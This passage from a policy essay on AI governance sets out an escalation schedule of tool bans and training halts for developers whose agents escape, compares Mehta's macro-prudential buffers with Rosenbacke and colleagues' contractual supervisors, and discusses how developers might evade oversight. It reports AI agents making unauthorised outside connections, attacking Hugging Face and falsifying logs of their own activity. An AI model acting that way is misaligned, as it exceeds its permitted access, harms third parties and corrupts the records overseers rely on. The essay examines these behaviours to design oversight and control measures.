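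| Tool ban, day 10 | The evaluator finds a way out, or the developer refuses the test | The evaluator's report, or a record of the refusal | Cut the agents off from all tools within 24 hours and finish repairs within 7 days | A judge rules within 3 days | The run passes a new test, and the agents get their tools back within 24 hours |
| Halt, day 17 | The run fails again, or the developer refuses the test or breaks the ban | A second report and independent network records | Save the model and stop within 24 hours | A judge rules within 5 days | The run passes a test and resumes within 24 hours |

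Deadlines would keep running during an appeal unless the panel or judge suspended the order. The halt would end after 30 days unless a judge renewed it. If agents were attacking other organisations' systems, the regulator could go straight to the halt, which answers Baldwin and Black's objection to escalating slowly when one failure could be catastrophic.

The developer should be able to survive the halt, because it could keep selling its existing models and later resume the run from the saved copy. At the recent rate of progress, a company that stopped all its work for 30 days would forgo a gain of about 1.2 points on Epoch's index, and one that halted only a single run should forgo less.

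The law would also have to stop the regulator from expanding its demand. For example, the regulator could not prolong the halt to win a concession on copyright. It also could not fine the developer for an escape that the developer had reported and repaired by day 10, unless the developer had lied or been reckless.

The schedule starts only when someone recognises the problem, and recognising it may take much longer than the 17 days that follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until July. The trigger should therefore be simple, such as any outside connection that the developer can't explain within a day.

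### Delay, hiding and moving abroad

A developer that used up every deadline could keep training for 18 days after the notice, a fifth of a 90-day run. If the escape happened in the last two weeks, the developer could finish the run before the halt began, so the law would also have to bar it from using the finished model until it passed the test. With that addition, the schedule works well against delay.

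The schedule works less well against a developer that hides its activity. Even an honest company might hand over false records, because its AI agents could falsify them without its knowledge, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did with logs of their own activity. The regulator would need copies of the network records from an outside company, such as the internet provider. It could also punish falsification more heavily than the escape itself, which would discourage hiding without adding to the risk for a developer that reports honestly. But a developer with a secret data centre would never receive a notice. A secret run on 32,000 chips is unlikely, but the schedule offers almost no protection against small experiments.

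A developer would struggle to move a large run abroad in 17 days unless it already had enough chips there. But it could start its next run in another country, and the regulator could then restrict only its sales at home or its supply of chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest ways to control that supply, including a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and chips that won't work without a licence. The regulator could renew a licence once the developer passed its test, so the threat of losing it would be compellence, while a permanent ban on selling chips to the developer would be denial. Both measures would need the cooperation of the countries that make and host the chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware is not ready. The schedule is therefore weakest against a developer that another government is willing to protect.

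### Safety buffers and contracts

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a more gradual system for models that developers use internally. It is based on banking rules that require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. A developer with a riskier model would have to isolate it from networks, restrict its tools, deploy it more slowly or pay for more audits. These requirements would tighten when AI was advancing quickly and relax when progress slowed. They would tighten immediately if a model crossed a preset danger threshold.

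To estimate the harm a misaligned model could do, Mehta multiplies the computing power used to train it by its autonomy and its reach. He scores autonomy and reach from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. He also counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to hours from testers with better access. Under his provisional weights, 100 hours of testing count as 20 if the testers had only ordinary public access and as 100 if they had full access.

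In Mehta's system, a government coordinator would have the final say over how far to relax the requirements, but would have to respond publicly to a published index of how fast AI was advancing. A developer could therefore see when relief was due, but could not be sure of getting it. Scoring models against the industry's leaders creates another problem. A model half as autonomous as the leader scores 0.5. If the leader became twice as autonomous, the same model would score 0.25 and might face looser controls despite being no safer. The system would also begin as a voluntary pilot, because the American agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to enforce it.

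Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead let developers give an outsider the power to stop them by contract. A supervisor would work inside each company, with pay from a fund to which all the participating developers contributed. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If the developer still did nothing, the supervisor could block any of three actions:

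- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment

The contract could start without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with the New York clearing house, whose member banks agreed to examine one another before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house could suspend or expel a bank that failed its examination.

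Mehta's system is better suited to risks that build up slowly across the industry, while the contract is better suited to stopping an urgent decision. The contract is also more specific about who can order a halt. But developers would negotiate its terms, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that developers could fill it with exceptions, set the triggers too high to be reached, or end it when they disagree with the supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it would eventually need a law behind it. The contract would also offer limited relief, because it binds only those who sign it. A developer could satisfy its supervisor and still face a fine from the EU or a label from the Defense Department.
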